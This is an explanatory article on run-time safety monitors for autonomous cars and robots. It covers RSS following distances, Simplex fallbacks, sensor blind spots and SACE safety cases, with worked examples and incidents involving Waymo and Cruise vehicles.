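Even that depends on assumptions about other drivers. Suppose the gap is 43 metres and the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. It stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and the car behind could hit it at about 23 km/h, but only if the rear car sped up before reacting and then braked no harder than 4 m/s². If it held its speed while reacting, it would stop with three metres to spare. The formula therefore leaves some margin, but its proof no longer applies when the car ahead brakes harder than assumed.

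### Someone has to choose the limit

RSS defines words like "safe" and "reasonable" in numerical terms, which is an improvement over leaving them undefined, but it leaves the values open. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them, because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another.

The choice affects traffic flow. If every car is five metres long and keeps a 43-metre gap at 20 metres per second, a lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour. With 30-metre gaps it would carry about 2,060. If the formula allowed for a car ahead that could stop instantly, the gap would be 68 metres and the lane would carry fewer than 1,000. Other drivers also tend to move into a long gap. The car behind then has to brake to reopen it, which may surprise whoever is following.

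A cautious limit can stop a robot from doing its job among people on foot. The 80 centimetres in the warehouse example was based on the pallet staying still. If the robot must allow for a worker who might walk towards it at 1.5 metres per second, it needs another 1.35 metres, or about 2.1 metres in all. It could then never pass anyone standing in the three-metre corridor, and would freeze as robots do in crowds. To get past, it has to predict that the worker won't step in front of it.

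Limits also have to cover the right hazard. A Waymo in an empty, closed freeway lane would satisfy the following-distance formula because there is no car ahead of it. To keep it out, a monitor would need a definition of a closed lane that works even when the cones are far apart or have fallen over. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, describe defining the bounds correctly as one of the biggest challenges with run-time monitors. Simplex is better suited to preventing an F-16 from flying into the ground, because everyone agrees that this must not happen and maps show where the ground is.

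Engineers can derive the limits from data instead, but the results need checking. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, used simulated runs to refine the operating limits of a car that parks itself. In their example, one resulting rule appears to put the car outside its limits above about 44 km/h in certain light. Another appears to put it back inside above about 57 km/h, unless it is raining hard. An engineer writing the limits by hand would be unlikely to rule out the lower speed and allow the higher one. The rules only illustrate the method, but they show that learning limits from data can produce results as odd as those of a learned controller.

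### What the monitor misses

A monitor can act only on what its sensors report. In the parking system that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance describe, the emergency brake comes on when a neural network detects an obstacle within a critical distance. If the network misses a pedestrian, the brake won't come on. The RSS formula has the same weakness, since a sensor that overstates distances by 10% will measure a 39-metre gap as a safe 43 metres.

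A separate radar for the monitor would help if it fails in different conditions from the camera. Hawkins and colleagues say that the monitor should be independent of the components it watches, although it may use the same inputs. They also say that two identical components will fail on the same inputs. The computer is also shared. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. The system loses this protection if an operating system fault stops the monitor or the simple controller.

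Some faults leave no sign for a monitor to detect. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, shows that if a faulty run and a normal one produce the same observations, no monitor can tell them apart. Other faults always show up eventually, but there is no limit on how long this can take. Suppose the warehouse robot's brakes have worn out, and its monitor measures only speed and distance. Everything will look normal until the robot has to brake, and by then the monitor is relying on the worn-out brakes to stop it.

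Many recent monitors estimate how much to trust a network under current conditions. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance combine the network's uncertainty with measurements of light, fog, rain and speed to calculate a confidence score and how uncertain that score is. Someone still has to decide how low the score may fall before the car stops. If the threshold is too strict, the car stops unnecessarily, and if it is too lenient, the monitor misses real dangers.

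An invented example shows how much this depends on the road. A car meets ten dangers in a million minutes of driving, and each has a 50% chance of injuring someone if the monitor misses it. A sensitive monitor catches 99% of the dangers but raises a false alarm in one safe minute in 1,000. A less sensitive one catches 80% and raises a false alarm in one safe minute in 10,000. Every alarm makes the car stop where it is. One stop in 10,000 injures someone on a quiet street, compared with one in 100 on a freeway.

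| Monitor | Dangers missed | False alarms | Injuries on quiet streets | Injuries on freeways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Less sensitive | 2 | 100 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Sensitive | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.15 | 10 |

The sensitive monitor is clearly the best on quiet streets, but on freeways it is worse than having no monitor. A developer who reported only that it catches 99% of dangers would omit the most important number for freeways.

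### When stopping is the hazard

Simplex needs a fallback that is both simple and safe. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that ground vehicles can stop in a safe place, while aeroplanes, which can't stop in the air, can circle. Stopping is nearly always good enough for a slow warehouse robot, but whether a car can stop safely depends on where it is on the road.

The clearest example is from October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101. According to Understanding AI, the car stopped on a rainy morning about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. A pickup truck went over the railing after an SUV tried to get round the stopped car. Two of the pickup's passengers complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

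A driver who left the ramp at 20 metres per second and only then noticed the car 30 metres ahead would reach it in 1.5 seconds. Even if she reacted in one second and braked at 8 m/s², she would need 45 metres to stop. Four drivers avoided the car, perhaps because they saw it earlier or were going more slowly, but a fallback shouldn't depend on other drivers doing either.

The car did what cars usually do when they reach a limit. Driving on to the next exit would have broken the rule against using freeways, but it might well have been safer, since the car could presumably still keep to its lane and avoid other vehicles. Hawkins and colleagues list reasons why a system may operate outside its ODD, including cases where it can't hand over control and carrying on is the safest option. They also describe a shuttle that loses its long-range sensors and continues at low speed to a safe place.

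Crashes raise the same problem. In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard, but she ended up underneath it, and it dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars more reluctant to move after a collision because of this case. But staying put can also be wrong, as it was when a Waymo stopped on a teenager's foot in Arizona.

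To choose correctly in both cases, a car has to detect whether anyone is under it and where. On US 101 it would have had to determine that there was no shoulder and how far away the next exit was. A fallback that can do all this is no longer simple, and it would be almost as hard to verify as the controller it is meant to replace. This seems to be the most serious objection to using Simplex on public roads. The problem is worse for fleets, because a lost connection can trigger the fallback in many cars at once.

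A human driver is also a poor fallback if she has been doing something else. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that drivers can take about 35 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over from an automated car. At 20 metres per second, the car covers 700 metres in that time.

### Putting the limits into a safety case

Limits are still useful despite these objections, but each objection means that a limit is safe only under certain conditions. The developer has to state and defend those conditions in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The University of York's SACE guidance explains how to build one for an autonomous system. Version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly changes the part about verification.

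The main claim in SACE is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The developer divides this into claims about operation inside and outside the ODD. For the first, she identifies dangerous scenarios, writes requirements that address them, and shows that the design meets those requirements. For the second, she has to show that the system detects when it is leaving its ODD, crosses the boundary safely, and has a strategy for keeping the risk low once outside. A reviewer of such a safety case for the car on US 101 could have asked what the car would do on a freeway with no shoulder.

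SACE uses the RSS following distance as an example of a safety requirement, and insists that the developer validate and record the assumptions behind it. For a car that relies on that distance, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence before release | Remaining doubt | What to record in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 43-metre gap is enough at 20 m/s | The proof | Cars ahead may brake harder than 8 m/s² | How hard cars ahead brake |
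| The car measures the gap correctly | Sensor tests in rain and at night | Spray may hide a car from both camera and radar | Times when camera and radar disagree |
| The car can stop safely outside its ODD | Simulated stops | There may be no shoulder | Every stop in a traffic lane |

Limits make some of this doubt much easier to measure. Suppose the developer claims that fewer than one in 10,000 hard stops by cars ahead exceed 8 m/s². By the 3/*F* calculation, she needs to record 30,000 hard stops with none above that value. A fleet that encounters 1,000 a week can do this in 30 weeks, whereas showing directly that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do takes hundreds of millions of miles. The record also remains valid after software updates, because it describes other drivers. The recorded stops may not support her claim, since many modern cars can brake at 9 or 10 m/s² on dry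 asphalt. She can then raise B to 10 m/s², which lengthens the gap from 43 metres to 48.

The other records are less conclusive. Records of disagreements between camera and radar omit the times when both missed the same car. A list of stops in traffic lanes shows how often the fallback leaves a car there, but a company may need years of driving to learn how often such stops lead to injuries.

SACE covers only the work before a system goes into service, although its main claim covers the system's whole life. The company therefore has to add its own plan for monitoring the fleet, including which results would make it tighten a limit or withdraw the cars. Run-time monitors can supply some of the data. Hawkins and colleagues suggest using them to track gradual changes as well as immediate danger, since a slow decline in performance may be an early sign of unsafe behaviour.

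Some doubt will remain in the case whatever the company records, because nobody will think of every dangerous scenario inside the ODD, and the ones they miss will have no requirement and no limit. Hawkins and colleagues ask the developer to justify her confidence that she has missed few of them. A reviewer can challenge that justification but can't calculate whether it is right.

The guidance also does not define "sufficiently safe". When the UK Law Commission asked the public whether automated cars should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no crashes, or safer than the average driver, no answer won a majority. Hawkins and colleagues point out that, in practice, the engineers who build the car decide which risks are acceptable, while passengers and other road users bear them.
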